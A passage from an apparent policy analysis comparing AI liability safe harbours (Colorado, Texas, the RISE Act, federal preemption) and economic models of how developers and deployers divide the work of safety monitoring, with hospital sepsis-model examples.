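| RISE Act (developers only) | No, but documents must stay current | Partly: developers must publish failures they discover | No inspection required | Recklessness for developers, ordinary liability for deployers | Published limitations, plus a suit against the deployer | The professional or hospital |
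| Federal preemption of damages suits | Only if Congress requires it | Only if Congress says so | A federal regulator, if Congress gives one the job | Possibly none under state law | Not through the blocked suits | Possibly nobody |

Colorado's 2024 act set the best conditions for protection but offered little in return, since it protected deployers only from the attorney general. It handled monitoring records sensibly, letting the attorney general demand a deployer's risk policy, assessments and records while exempting them from public records requests. Deployers could also hand over lawyers' advice without losing its confidentiality. A regulator could therefore have examined a landlord's test results without making them public for claimants' lawyers to search, and a rejected tenant could still have sought them in a discrimination suit.

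The 2024 act also spared banks duplicate checks while still requiring monitoring. A bank complied automatically if financial regulators examined it under AI rules that were equally strict and required regular audits for discrimination. Texas law, however, treats a federally insured bank as complying with the state's discrimination provision if the bank obeys banking law in general, whether or not anybody audits its lending model.

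Colorado's 2026 act does little to make deployers monitor for harm, but it gives people more information. It will let someone whom a deployer has turned down ask for the name, version and developer of the system involved, although the deployer may withhold trade secrets. Developers will have to tell deployers about material updates, and both will have to keep compliance records for at least three years. A bank that receives notice of an update, does not retest its lending model and then faces a discrimination suit will struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a change. These provisions help most where people already have a claim and a lawyer.

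Texas has the weakest design of the state laws. Its courts can impose up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation, which ought to make a deployer act quickly on a bad test result, but the discovery defence, read literally, removes that liability altogether.

Under the RISE Act, hospitals would stay answerable, but perhaps only for checking individual results and not for monitoring the model's performance over time. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis describes professionals as keeping a duty to "verify the system's outputs". A doctor can verify one patient's result, but that won't tell her whether the model has started to miss more cases. To find out, somebody at the hospital has to compare hundreds of predictions with later diagnoses, and the hospital's incentive to do this would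 have to come from the threat of ordinary negligence suits.

Preemption of damages suits is the most dangerous design in the table because it could remove residual liability without replacing it with another check.

### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

A legislature that wants more monitoring might put the whole duty on deployers, since they can see what happens to patients and applicants. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make the final product less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a "domain specialist" adapts it for one use, as a hospital might by tuning a general model on its own records. They agree how to share the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds to it. In the simplest version, their payoffs are:

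**developer's payoff = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²**

**specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²**

Here β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a constant (c₀ or c₁), so each further improvement costs more than the last.

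Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer takes safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.38, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist will have to reach 0.38 alone. The developer earns very slightly more, the specialist's payoff falls to about 0.05, and final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

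Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version, if the firms share revenue, there is always some weak standard for the specialist that backfires. The problem is worse when the developer takes a larger share, which is a concern for hospitals with one dominant supplier. A standard at or above the level the firms would reach without it cannot backfire. Standards for both firms can help everyone. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist doubles final safety and raises each firm's payoff to 0.25, because each can count on the other to meet its standard.

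The model doesn't include liability or monitoring, and its firms choose a level of safety only once. It also assumes that a safer product earns more, which is doubtful for tenant screening, since landlords pay for the software but rejected applicants suffer from its mistakes. Still, the developer's reasoning applies to safe harbours. If the law shields developers and hospitals must run basic checks, a developer may leave more faults for the hospitals to find. A legislature that shields developers should therefore require them to do some of the monitoring, for example by comparing error rates across the hospitals that use a model.

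Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that a deployer should post a bond that caps its liability for authorised use of an AI agent. In each period, people affected by the agent pay to support or oppose letting it run. For each side, the scheme adds up the square roots of the payments and squares the total, so five supporters who pay 4 each count for 100, while one objector who pays 36 counts for 36. If net support is high enough and the agent is within its certified safety limits, it gets a hardware-enforced licence for a limited amount of computing. The deployer forfeits the bond if an authorised run causes verified harm, but owes nothing more unless the agent runs outside the authorised range, in which case its liability has no cap.

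This design does well on some of the six questions, because protection has to be renewed every period and the bond leaves some liability in place. But the bond would have to be large. In the hospital example, if 40% of harm were verified, the hospital would monitor only if the bond exceeded $937,500, nearly the full $1,000,000 of harm. With a $500,000 bond, monitoring would be worth only $32,000 a year to the hospital, about half of what it costs.

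The authorised range is a bigger problem. Chandra and colleagues would cap liability only for conduct that hardware can confirm, such as which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it kept to approved tools. A sepsis model that starts to miss more patients can pass all of those checks, so the hospital's liability would stay capped. An audit or a court-like process would decide separately whether the model harmed anyone. The bond also compensates harmed people only if they had paid to oppose the agent, so a patient who had never heard of the tool would get nothing.

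Chandra and colleagues accept that their scheme does not suit harm that is diffuse, delayed or contested, which rules out most hiring, lending and tenant screening. They think it suits, for example, an agent that allocates power on an electricity grid, where everyone can see whether the grid stayed up. But other safe harbours could borrow the idea of an authorised range. If a hospital had tested a model only on adults in general wards, it could lose its protection as soon as it used the model on children. A court could check whether the hospital had done so much more easily than it could judge whether the hospital's monitoring was adequate.

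### What demanding designs cost

Colorado's 2024 act came closest to passing the six tests, but the legislature repealed it before any deployer could use its safe harbour. According to *Colorado Act Legislation*, the law firm Taft's account of the replacement, critics feared significant costs for companies with employees or customers in the state, and many in the technology industry said the act would drive companies away. Both groups had an interest in lighter rules. Even so, a safe harbour that businesses find too demanding may not last long enough to get deployers to monitor for harm.

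Demanding conditions also make protection less certain, because each one gives the two sides something else to argue about in court. Deployers want a safe harbour largely for its certainty. Maryland's HB 712 offered businesses a presumption in their favour, yet the state's main business lobby, the Maryland Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. Its testimony, *House Bill 712* (2026), objected to "uncertain and expansive liability" from the new claims the bill would create, and the presumption evidently did not reassure the Chamber. Trial lawyers opposed the presumption for the opposite reason.

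A regulator could restore some certainty by approving a deployer's monitoring plan in advance. If harm followed, the parties would argue mainly about whether the deployer had kept to the plan. The approval would have to expire on a set date, or earlier if the model changed. The regulator would also need enough expert staff to reject bad plans.

Even a condition that seems clear, such as testing every quarter, leaves room for dispute. Suppose a hospital checks a sepsis model against 50 confirmed cases each quarter and investigates if the model misses 15 or more. If the model normally misses 20% of cases, the hospital will have a false alarm about 6% of the time. If the model worsens and misses 30%, the hospital will detect the change only about 55% of the time. A second hospital that checks 200 cases and investigates at 50 or more misses will have a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect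 the change about 95% of the time. Both hospitals could truthfully say that they tested every quarter, but the second would be much more likely to notice the problem that quarter.

A rule could set a minimum number of cases, but many small deployers could not meet it, and the expense would be hardest on them. Suppose a clinic has a tenth of the hospital's patients, so an undetected failure does $100,000 of harm. Much of the work of monitoring does not depend on the number of patients, so monitoring costs the clinic $30,000 a year. It would prevent only $16,000 of harm a year on average, so requiring the clinic to monitor on its own would waste money.

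Colorado's 2024 act exempted many small deployers, although they had to pass on to consumers any suitable assessment the developer had supplied. Such an exemption saves money but may leave nobody comparing the tool's predictions with what happened to the clinic's patients. Shared monitoring would be better. If ten such clinics using the same model shared one $60,000 monitoring programme, they could prevent $160,000 of harm a year, and they would have ten times as many cases on which to test the model. A safe harbour could count shared monitoring towards its conditions, as long as each clinic still checked, as far as its few cases allowed, that the model worked on its own patients.
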